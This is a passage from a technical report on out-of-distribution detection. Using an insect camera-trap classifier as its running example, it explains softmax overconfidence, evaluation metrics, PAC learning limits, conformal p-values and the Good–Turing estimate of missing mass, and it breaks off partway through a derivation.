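# Learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs when some classes are unknown

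## What is an out-of-distribution detector asked to do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of recognising inputs unlike a system's training data. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. What happens next depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives two examples. A self-driving car that encounters an object absent from its training data should warn the driver and hand over control. A classifier of food photographs should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish. Nobody can list in advance everything such systems will encounter, so the detector usually has to work without examples of the inputs it should flag.

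### The insect classifier

Suppose a camera trap photographs insects and a program names the species in each photograph. The photograph is the *input* and the species is its *class*. The program is a *classifier*, which takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. This classifier learned from 1,000 photographs that biologists had labelled, and its list has ten species.

The site, the season and the camera together make some photographs common and others rare. A *distribution* describes this by assigning a probability to every possible photograph together with its species. The 1,000 training photographs are a *random sample* from the distribution if each came from it independently of the others. An input is *in-distribution* when it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different one. Both terms describe a photograph's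 origin, which the detector has to infer from the pixels alone.

Once the trap is in use, it catches species outside the ten. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, in which a classifier identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can notice environmental change. The classifier assigns a specimen of an unlisted species to a listed one, and the scientists draw wrong conclusions from the counts. Lengthening the list would only partly help, because biologists have yet to describe an estimated 86% of land species, according to *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of moth photographs. Of the roughly two million species in the Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, only 65% have any record in the main shared database of sightings.

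### Why an unlisted insect gets a listed name

Most neural-network classifiers compute one number per listed class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For a photograph $x$, a species $c$ with logit $z_c(x)$, and ten species in all,

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

The ten probabilities add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows, and there is no eleventh probability for "none of these". The classifier returns the species with the highest probability, so it assigns one of the ten names to an insect of any other species.

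A classifier trained on ten species could still label a picture of an eleventh with low confidence. Probabilities of about 10% for each species would be a useful warning. But the softmax exponentiates the logits, which magnifies modest differences. If one logit is 5 and the other nine are 1, the leading species receives 86%, and if the 5 becomes a 7, it receives 98%. Training adjusts the logits only on pictures of the ten species, so it doesn't directly keep the largest logit low on an eleventh. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

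The same fault is easier to picture in older classifiers. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha et al., 2013) describes it for support vector machines, which in their simplest form separate classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary gets the same label, however far it lies from any training example. A classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds may therefore label a raccoon as a dog.

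A classifier's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether an input belongs to a known class. It can be low for a blurred picture of a known species and high for an unknown moth that closely resembles a single known one. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the subject, states that "uncertain is not unknown". In *CUBE*, a method for recognising insect species, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the unknown species that are hardest to detect lie near just a few known ones, and that a classifier can assign them to any of these with high confidence. Models that match photographs to written names have the same problem because they choose among the names the user supplies. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, attributes a closed-set bias to them for this reason.

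*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more radical objection. A classifier learns which known label fits an input best, whereas detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different distribution. The paper argues that no refinement of the classifier's uncertainty can turn an answer to the first question into an answer to the second. This seems logically right, but it doesn't settle how often the two answers agree, which is more often than the 91% figure suggests.

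### Scores, thresholds and errors

Real digits drew even higher confidence, on the whole, than noise did. Confidence can thus be worthless as a probability and still good for ranking, and Hendrycks and Gimpel built their baseline detector on that. In effect its score $s(x)$ is 1 minus the largest softmax probability, and it flags the input when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two rates describe how such a detector performs:

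$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ in-distribution}), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P(s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ out-of-distribution}).$$

Suppose that the trap takes 2,000 new pictures, 100 of which show species outside the list, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed species | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Unlisted species | 60 | 40 | 100 |

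The false-alarm rate is 95/1,900, or 5%, and the detection rate is 60%. A biologist who checks the 155 flagged pictures will find that 95 of them are ordinary. That proportion can't be calculated from the two rates alone, because it also depends on how common unlisted insects are. If only 10 of the 2,000 pictures showed unlisted insects, the same detector would flag about 105 pictures, about six of them correctly.

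A lower threshold catches more unlisted insects but raises more false alarms. Chen and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 5% because few taxonomists are available to check the flags. Liu and colleagues instead want the system to flag, say, 95% of the unlisted insects with as few false alarms as possible. To fix the false-alarm rate, the designer holds back some pictures of the ten species and picks the threshold that 5% of their scores exceed. Fixing the detection rate is harder because nobody has collected pictures of the unlisted species, so the designer needs further data or an assumption to stand in for them.

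To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers lower $\tau$ step by step and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If three listed insects score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unlisted ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unlisted insect scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. On the random noise that received 91% confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector reached an AUROC of 90%.

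AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unknown inputs are, so it can make a detector look much better than it is. Tan and colleagues tested CUBE on insects from Barro Colorado Island in Panama and obtained an AUROC of 96.1%, the best of all the methods they compared. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown insects, the false-alarm rate was 16.1%. Chen and colleagues assembled the test set, which has 197 pictures of unknown insects from the island and 18,163 of known Central American species. At that threshold, CUBE would catch about 187 of the unknown insects and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Rarity does affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the detection rate. CUBE scored 38.8% on that measure.

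According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, benchmarks commonly report AUROC or the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. What counts as a true or false positive depends on which group a paper treats as positive. Chen and colleagues treat the unknown species as positive, so a false positive is a known species flagged as unknown. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats ordinary images as positive. The drop it reports in the false positive rate, from 34.7% to 4.3%, is therefore a drop in the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector wrongly accepts while accepting 95% of ordinary ones.

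### New class, new setting, rare input

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for situations that call for quite different responses from whoever runs the trap.

The camera may photograph an eleventh species. No name on the classifier's list would be correct, so the classifier should not give one. The appearance of a new class is called *semantic shift*.

A listed species may instead appear in the rain, or against a pale wall when all the training pictures had dark bark. This is *covariate shift*, and a good classifier should still name the species correctly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a classifier of cats and dogs that is shown a dog in a raincoat (covariate shift) and a fox (semantic shift).

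Or the input may be unusual, such as a listed moth on its back with half a wing gone. Such pictures are in the training distribution but have low probability under it. Flagging them is a false alarm, though a biologist might be glad to see some of them. Insect data contain many such cases. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024), which presents a large dataset for insect monitoring, lists "long-tailed data", in which a few species are common and very many are rare, among the field's main difficulties. Long tails also make it harder to distinguish a rare input from a new class. If a species accounts for one photograph in a thousand, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The classifier then has no examples of the species, even though it was in the distribution. Standard learning theory treats every new class this way, as part of the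 distribution but missing from the sample, so nothing counts as out-of-distribution.

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its class. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each class given the photograph, stays the same. For semantic shift, Tamang and colleagues require a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, whereas Yang and colleagues require one in $P(Y)$, the overall frequency of the classes. But $P(Y)$ also changes when a listed moth doubles in number, and a detector should not flag that change. A new class is one that appears in use but whose probability in training was zero, or too small to leave any example.

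Semantic and covariate shift can also occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, so an unlisted moth at a new site differs from the training data along both, and a detector that flags it may be responding only to the site. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by masking parts of the photographs. Hiding the background lowered the AUROC of a confidence-based detector only from 80% to 76%, while hiding the moth lowered it to 47%, no better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel's original tests used both kinds of shift without separating them. Held-out news topics were new classes, while tweets given to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text contained familiar parts of speech in an unfamiliar style.

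The kind of shift that matters depends on the job. A factory inspector wants to find scratches, even though a scratched part is still the same kind of part. The right response also varies. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model. Most research on detection targets semantic shift, and from here on this report deals mainly with *unknown classes*, which are kinds of input that occur in use but have no examples in the training data.

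Some unknown classes are harder to detect than others. Researchers call inputs that resemble the known classes *near-OOD* and those that do not *far-OOD*. For a classifier of north-eastern American moths, Chen and colleagues found that softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 94.3% on creatures other than moths, 93.6% on Australian moths, and 86.7% on moths from the region and its surroundings that were not among the known classes. They suggest that species living near each other are more often close relatives, and so look more alike. A biologist hoping to discover local species would be most interested in this last group, which is the hardest to detect.

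### The names of the problem

Out-of-distribution detection has gone by several names, including *novelty detection*. Bishop (1994) took up the problem in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* because industrial users had no good way to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He proposed measuring how far new inputs differed from the training data, and demonstrated the method on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

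Scheirer and colleagues gave *open-set recognition* its first formal treatment in 2013. Their classifier must either name one of the known classes or reject the input. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}},$$

where the target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the insect classifier must identify its ten species and the trap catches fifty, openness is 42%. If the trap catches only the ten, it is zero.

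In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote about *open category detection* and called the unfamiliar inputs "aliens". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name *out-of-distribution detection* to Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, when that paper appeared at a conference.

The names reflect some real differences. In novelty detection, as Yang and colleagues define it, a detector only has to decide whether an input is new. In open-set recognition, it must also classify the inputs that are not new. OOD detection usually requires this too, and for a time it differed from open-set recognition mainly in how it was tested. Open-set researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers took the unknown inputs from a different dataset. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection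 and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Miyai, Yang and colleagues concluded that the two had merged, although the insect researchers of 2025 and 2026 still write "open-set".

The same survey describes a change in the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD). Many detectors now use CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of images and text to match one with the other. CLIP may well have been trained on images of foxes, so whether a fox is OOD can no longer depend on CLIP's training data. Researchers who use CLIP count an input as OOD when it fits none of the class names the user supplied. In a 2025 survey, Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should handle both kinds of shift at once, by naming the dog in the raincoat and rejecting the fox. They add that the field has not yet settled on best practices for detecting shifts in complex real-world data.

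## Why does standard learning theory leave nothing to detect?

Learning theory studies how many examples a program needs before it performs well on inputs it has not seen. Its standard framework, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant asked which concepts a program could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, and allowed those examples to follow any distribution.

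### The PAC setting

The version in common use, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) set out in *Understanding Machine Learning*, starts with a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs and a fixed set $\mathcal{Y}$ of labels. For the insect trap these are all possible photographs and the ten species names. An unknown distribution $D$ gives a probability to every pair of a photograph and a label. The learner receives $m$ pairs, each an independent draw from $D$, and returns a classifier $h$. The error of $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from the same $D$:

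$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[h(x) \neq y].$$

The learner picks $h$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates that the designer chose before seeing any data, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. The set $\mathcal{H}$ is *PAC learnable* if there are a learning algorithm and a function $m_{\mathcal{H}}$ with the following property. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution $D$, a sample of at least $m_{\mathcal{H}}(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs leads the algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to a classifier with

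$$L_D(h) \leq \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L_D(h') + \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the word "approximately" and $\delta$ for "probably". The required sample size may depend on both, but not on $D$.

A small example shows how such a guarantee can hold for every $D$ at once. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one of which never errs. A candidate whose error exceeds 1% labels a random photograph correctly with probability below 0.99, so it labels $m$ photographs correctly with probability below $0.99^m$, which is at most $e^{-0.01m}$. The chance that any such candidate labels all $m$ correctly is therefore at most $1{,}000e^{-0.01m}$, which drops below 5% at $m = 991$. A learner that picks any candidate consistent with 991 random photographs has at least a 95% chance of an error of 1% or less, whichever insects live at the site.

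### Every test input comes from D

This promise concerns fresh draws from $D$, so it assumes that a single distribution produces both the training and the test data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this assumption rarely holds in practice. When it does hold, every photograph the trap takes is in-distribution by definition, however odd it looks, because there is no second distribution for it to come from.

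Suppose an eleventh species turns up, although $D$ gives it probability zero. Two classifiers that agree on the ten listed species but disagree on the eleventh have the same error. Adding an eleventh label, "none of these", doesn't help, because $D$ never produces it. Using that label on a listed species is a mistake, and using it on the eleventh species doesn't change the error. Rejecting an input therefore never lowers $L_D$.

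Research on detection has to put a second distribution in. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, model the inputs that arrive in use as a mixture,

$$D_{\text{use}} = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of out-of-distribution inputs and the learner sees examples of $D_{\text{in}}$ only. When $\pi$ is zero, their definition of learnability turns into the ordinary PAC one. Standard theory is thus the special case in which nothing unfamiliar ever arrives. Theorists also lack an equivalent for systems that perform well on unfamiliar inputs. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a 2025 talk, lists as an open problem whether anyone can explain that success as PAC learning explained success within a distribution.

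### A finite sample cannot rule an input out

A detector would have trouble working out from the sample which inputs $D$ never produces, because the theory allows every $D$, including those that produce a given insect very rarely.

Let $p$ be the share of photographs that show a particular species. The probability that one random photograph does not show the species is $1-p$, and the probability that none of $m$ independent photographs shows it is $(1-p)^m$, which is nearly $e^{-pm}$ when $p$ is small. The earlier figure of 37%, for a one-in-a-thousand species and 1,000 photographs, is the case $pm = 1$.

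Now run the calculation the other way. The sample of 1,000 contains no specimen of the species, and the question is how common the species could still be. Setting the chance of a complete miss to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If the species made up more than 0.3% of photographs, a sample of this size would have contained it more than 95% of the time, so its absence implies, with 95% confidence, that its share is below about 0.3%. For a sample of $m$ photographs, the bound is roughly $3/m$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three thousand photographs lower the bound to 0.1%, and three million lower it to one in a million. No finite sample lowers it to zero, so no finite sample can establish that the species is not in the distribution.

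Suppose the site follows either a distribution $D$, which contains only the ten listed species, or $D'$, which is 99.99% $D$ and 0.01% an eleventh species. A photograph of the eleventh species is out-of-distribution under $D$ but in-distribution under $D'$. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 from $D'$ contains no specimen of the eleventh species and looks exactly like a sample from $D$, so a learner cannot tell from the training data which distribution the site follows.

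This ignorance does little harm in ordinary classification because the error is an average over $D$. A species with a share below 0.3% can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the error, which the tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for. Detection has no such bound, because an insect that was rare or absent in training may be common in use. If a species grows from 0.1% to 5% of the catch, a classifier that always gets it wrong loses 5 percentage points of accuracy on it instead of 0.1.

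The argument so far assumes that photographs are already sorted into species. Pixels alone don't provide this sorting, because practically every photograph is unique, so a new picture of the most common listed moth is as absent from the training data as a picture of a fox. Valiant illustrated the difficulty with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of its own type, a small sample provides almost no information about the rest. If the urn holds only $S$ types, a sample of $2h(S + \ln h)$ marbles is enough, with probability above $1 - 1/h$, to limit the missing mass, the fraction of marbles whose types the sample missed, to at most $1/h$. For 50 types and $h = 100$, about 10,900 marbles are enough to limit it to 1%, whatever the frequencies of the types. Absence from the training data is therefore informative only after somebody has grouped the inputs, and even then the sample may have missed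 some types.

### Training on everything

Adding the unknown classes to the training data would restore the PAC guarantee, but it would leave the detector with nothing to flag. Suppose biologists photographed every insect, leaf, fox and thumb that could ever appear in front of the trap's camera, in the proportions in which they will appear there, and labeled each one. Training and test data would again share one distribution, and every photograph would have a correct name on the list.

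Garov and Chaudhuri remark that detection is broadly equivalent to PAC learning with the examples of one label removed from the training set. Fang and colleagues likewise treat all unknown classes as a single extra label, which turns the insect problem into classification with eleven labels and no training examples of the eleventh. If the training set included those examples, this would be an ordinary classification problem. The whole difficulty of detection comes from their absence, so a better classifier of the ten listed species doesn't by itself remove it.

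Adding some of the unknown classes to the training data still leaves the others unknown. Training on foxes makes foxes a known class, but beetles that nobody has described remain unknown. If a designer fills an "other" class with whatever pictures are available, the guarantee covers only new pictures from the same collection, mixed in the same proportions. Language models come closest to training on everything because their training text covers so much of what people have written, so it is hard to say what would count as an unknown class for them.

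### Testing a whole batch

Statisticians can detect that data come from a new distribution by using a *two-sample test*. The test takes one sample from a distribution $p$ and another from a distribution $q$, and measures whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain if $p$ and $q$ were the same. It doesn't require knowing either distribution or assume that the new data come from $D$, so it seems to be a counterexample to the argument above.

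Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried such tests on images. They reduced each image to a short list of numbers, ran a test on the two sets of numbers, and repeated this for many artificial changes to the data. Using an existing classifier's outputs as the numbers worked best. Suppose the insect trap's classifier labels 100 of 1,000 held-out photographs as hawk moths, and then 160 of the next 1,000 that the trap takes. If nothing had changed, the gap between the two shares would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The observed gap of six points is four times that, so something has almost certainly changed.

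The 60 extra pictures may show an unlisted relative of the hawk moth, or it may be a good summer for hawk moths, with no new species. The counts are the same in both cases, so the test result is too. One of the artificial changes in *Failing Loudly* was of the second kind. It removed some images of a single class, which altered the proportions without introducing anything new. The paper also states that its framework cannot decide whether a given sample is in- or out-of-distribution. The closest it comes is a second classifier, trained to tell old data from new, which ranks the new images by how confidently it assigns them to the new batch. At the trap, that ranking would tend to put hawk moths at the top, whether or not their species was listed.

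A batch test also works only when there are many newcomers, because one unlisted beetle among 1,000 photographs hardly changes any of the counts. The test is therefore useful for flagging newcomers at the site as a whole, but a biologist still has to go and look for them.

### A false-alarm rate guaranteed in advance

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that judges inputs one at a time. It needs a score, which can come from any model, and a set of ordinary inputs that the model was not trained on.

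Suppose the biologists label 99 further photographs of the ten species, and that a high score marks an unusual picture. The detector scores all 99. When a new photograph $x$ arrives, it scores that too, counts how many of the held-out scores are at least as high, and computes the *conformal p-value*:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}, \qquad n = 99.$$

Bates and colleagues use low scores to mark outliers, so their inequality is reversed. If three of the 99 held-out photographs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100. The detector flags a photograph when its p-value is 0.05 or less, which happens when at most four of the 99 score at least as high.

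This limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. Suppose the new photograph comes from $D$. Then it and the 99 held-out photographs are 100 independent draws from one distribution, and the score treats them all alike. Every ordering of their scores is equally likely, so the new photograph is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. The detector flags it if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance. Ties between scores can only lower this chance. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of $D$ or the quality of the score, so the guarantee holds for any $D$ and any score.

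The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 photographs that the biologists might have collected, but they have only one set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the rate for a fixed set, which implies that about 44% of sets of this size leave the true false-alarm rate above 5%. Its rule of thumb is to hold out about 1,000 examples, which typically keeps the rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%. A designer with fewer examples can use a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for the threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under the target with a chosen probability. For 99 photographs, a 5% target and 90% confidence, the p-value cut-off drops from 0.05 to 0.02, so the detector will miss more unlisted insects.

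The 5% is also an average over the listed species, so a listed beetle that makes up 4% of the photographs could set off the alarm every time without breaking the guarantee. The held-out photographs also have to resemble the ordinary ones still to come. *A Gentle Introduction* mentions images collected in the morning for a system that will run in the afternoon. Photographs of listed moths in afternoon light are no longer draws from $D$, and alarms may become more frequent.

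### The same guarantee for a useless score

If the score were a random number unrelated to the photograph, the argument about rankings would still hold, and the detector would still flag 5% of listed insects on average. But it would also flag 5% of unlisted insects and 5% of foxes, because their scores would be just as random. In the earlier example of 2,000 pictures, both detectors would raise about 95 false alarms, but the random one would catch about five of the 100 unlisted insects instead of 60. Both detectors meet the same guarantee.

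Bates and colleagues prove a limit on the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, which sounds closer to what a biologist wants. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $N$ new inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k/N$ times the target share, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share rather than its average, and it allows the outliers to come from any distributions.

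A useless score passes this test too, usually by flagging nothing. With 2,000 photographs, a 10% target and 99 held-out pictures, the procedure must flag at least 200 photographs or none, because no p-value can be below 0.01. Random scores will seldom reach 200. Even a perfect score would nearly always flag nothing in the example with 100 unlisted insects, though 1,999 held-out pictures would lower the minimum from 200 to 10. So more data from the listed species can help only if the score is already good.

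A score can do worse than random guessing. One natural score is the probability that a generative model, a network trained to imitate the training images, assigns to a new image. The lower the probability, the stranger the image should be. Yet such models have given higher probabilities to out-of-distribution images than to images from the training distribution. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute this failure to errors in the models' estimates. A detector using such a score could hold its false-alarm rate at 5% and catch almost no unlisted insects.

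### What a detection guarantee would need

A detector with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of inputs and lets the rest through. Photographs of listed insects show how much of $D$ falls in the flagged set, so in-distribution data are enough to bound the false-alarm rate. The detection rate depends on where the unknown class falls, which those photographs don't show. Unless the detector flags every input, an unknown class could consist entirely of inputs it lets through, and the detector would never catch it.

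Insects don't evolve to evade a particular detector, which is probably why detectors often do well on benchmarks. But relying on this already assumes something about the unknown class. Zhang and colleagues prove that without some assumption about which out-of-distribution inputs are relevant, no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection. Fang and colleagues conclude that a theory of detection, unlike PAC theory, cannot cover every distribution.

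In practice, users often make the assumption when they choose a score. *A Gentle Introduction* advises choosing one that separates clean data from the type of outliers they expect. For example, a biologist who scores photographs by how unusual the wing pattern looks is assuming that unlisted species have unusual wing patterns. If they do, the detector may catch most of them. But if an unlisted moth differs from a listed one only in a feature the camera cannot resolve, no score computed from the photograph will flag it more often than the listed one.

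## How does grouping inputs make a new class visible?

Valiant's urn calculation worked because every marble came with a type, but photographs don't come with types, so we have to supply them. A *coarsening* is a rule that assigns every possible input to a *cell* and treats all inputs in the same cell as alike. Formally, it is a function $g$ from the set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ to a set of cells $\mathcal{C}$. Sorting photographs by species is a coarsening, and so is sorting them by brightness.

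"Coarsening" is a plain description, because researchers have no settled term for the idea. Papers on detection usually use the terms "partition", "feature map" or "representation". Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) come close in *Blind-Spot Mass* with "coarsening the state space", by which they mean merging states. Statisticians have an older use of the word, for labels. In an example from *Arbor* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026), some photographs of ships are labelled "container ship" and others only "cargo ship". The labels are *coarsened at random* if every type of cargo ship was equally likely to receive the broader label.

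### Flagging the empty cells

The simplest detector built on a coarsening flags an input when its cell holds no training example. For training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it applies the rule

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad g(x) \notin \{g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n)\}.$$

Its behaviour depends entirely on $g$. Take the insect trap with its 1,000 photographs of ten species, and let an eleventh species arrive.

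| Coarsening | Photographs of the ten listed species | Photographs of the eleventh species |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per photograph | all flagged | all flagged |
| One cell per species | none flagged | all flagged |
| One cell for all insects | none flagged | none flagged |

If each photograph had its own cell, the detector would pass only exact copies of training pictures. If all insects shared one cell, it would flag a fox but pass every insect, including new species. Grouping by species does what the biologist wants, because the detector then passes new photographs of known species and flags unknown species.

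This grouping has to work for species that nobody has listed, and the ten-species classifier doesn't provide it. The classifier's answers are a coarsening with ten cells, all of which contain training photographs, so an empty-cell detector built on them never flags an input.

*Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa* (Zito, Rigon and Dunson, 2022) describes how libraries of insect DNA cluster similar barcodes, which are sequences from one short region of the genome. Each cluster stands for a species, whether or not anyone has named it. A specimen whose barcode fits no cluster belongs to a group with no examples in the library. The clustering can cause false alarms by splitting one species into two clusters, or hide a new species by merging it with another.

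### Splitting cells raises both rates

Suppose a coarsening $g'$ is finer than $g$, meaning that it splits some cells of $g$ and merges none. Two inputs that share a cell under $g'$ then also share one under $g$. Now take an input $x$ that the detector flags under $g$. No training example shares its cell under $g$, so none can share its cell under $g'$ either, and the detector flags $x$ under $g'$ too. If $F_g$ is the set of flagged inputs, then

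$$F_g \subseteq F_{g'}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad Q(F_g) \leq Q(F_{g'}) \text{ for every distribution } Q.$$

Splitting cells can't lower the false-alarm rate or the detection rate. The first claim follows when $Q$ is the training distribution, and the second when $Q$ is the distribution of an unknown class. The result holds for every training sample and every unknown class.

Suppose the biologists sort by species and sex, and the females of one listed moth make up 0.1% of the catch. As calculated earlier for a species this rare, the 1,000 photographs have a 37% chance of including none of them. If they include none, every later photograph of one will cause a false alarm. But the finer cells would catch an unlisted moth that resembles only those females.

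The proof applies only when one coarsening splits the cells of the other. When two groupings cut the inputs in unrelated ways, either can do better on either count, and one can do better on both. For example, sorting moths by background colour would flag listed moths on an unfamiliar wall and pass unlisted moths on familiar bark, so sorting by species does better on both. Choosing a coarsening therefore means deciding which differences to ignore as well as how fine to make the cells.

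Pal and colleagues used data from wearable motion sensors to measure how much of a dataset ends up in groups too small to learn from as the grouping gets finer. They cut recordings of two people into 1,533 five-second windows. Grouping these by activity, such as walking, gave 14 groups. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of windows in groups that were too small rose at each step, and under a still finer grouping, about 95% were in groups of fewer than five. They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four characters of the diagnosis code, and they present the agreement as evidence of a general pattern. But splitting can only raise the share, so almost any dataset will reach 95% if it is divided finely enough. The figure therefore reflects the chosen grouping and the sample size as much as the hospital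 or the sensor.

### The false-alarm rate is the missing mass

An in-distribution input causes a false alarm exactly when it lands in an empty cell. If $p_c$ is the probability of cell $c$ under the training distribution, the false-alarm rate is

$$M_n = \sum_{c \text{ empty}} p_c,$$

which is the missing mass. With conformal p-values, the designer chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. Here the designer chooses the cells, and the rate follows from them and the sample.

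It might seem impossible to estimate the probability of cells that the sample never reached. Alan Turing found a way while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take a richer site, where biologists sort 1,000 random photographs into as many species as they find, and 18 of those species appear only once. Set aside one photograph at random and treat the other 999 as the sample. The photograph lands in an empty cell exactly when it was the only one of its species, which has a probability of 18 in 1,000. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is therefore

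$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{18}{1{,}000} = 1.8\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of *singletons*, the examples alone in their cell. A detector that flags new species at this site would raise a false alarm on roughly 1.8% of ordinary photographs. The formula also gives the right answer at the extremes. With one cell per photograph, all 1,000 are singletons and the estimate is 100%. With one cell for all insects, there are none and it is 0%.

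The argument strictly applies to a sample of 999 photographs, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives the excess as $1/n$ times the expected total probability of the species seen exactly once, which is less than 0.1 percentage points here. Chance can cause larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the expected squared error at $0.6179/n$ for any distribution, so the typical error for 1,000 photographs is at most about 2.5 points. That worst case requires a sample in which about four in ten photographs are singletons. A standard approximation for the typical error is $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}/n$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 18 singletons and, for example, ten species seen twice, this gives 0.6 points.

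The estimate is much less reliable in relative terms when the missing mass is very small. If no species appears exactly once in the sample, the estimate is zero, although a species with a share of one in ten thousand may well be missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

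The Good–Turing estimate also applies only to inputs collected in the same way as the sample. The Finnish library of insect and spider barcodes that Zito and colleagues used has 34,624 sequences from 10,985 species, of which 3,025 have a single sequence. This gives an estimated 8.7% chance that the next sequence belongs to a missing species. But taxonomists built the library to cover the species of Finland, so its proportions are not those of a trap in a Finnish forest, and the 8.7% doesn't predict how often the trap will catch a missing species.

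### A bound that holds before any data

A designer can compute the Good–Turing estimate only after collecting a sample. To decide beforehand how many photographs to collect, the designer can use a bound that depends only on the number of cells.

A cell with probability $p$ is empty after $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it contributes $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass. The contribution is small for a common cell, which is almost never empty, and also for a very rare one, which has little probability to lose. Setting the derivative to zero gives

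$$(1-p)^{n-1}\,\bigl[1 - (n+1)p\bigr] = 0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

At that value the contribution is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^n = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n+1} < \frac{1}{en},$$

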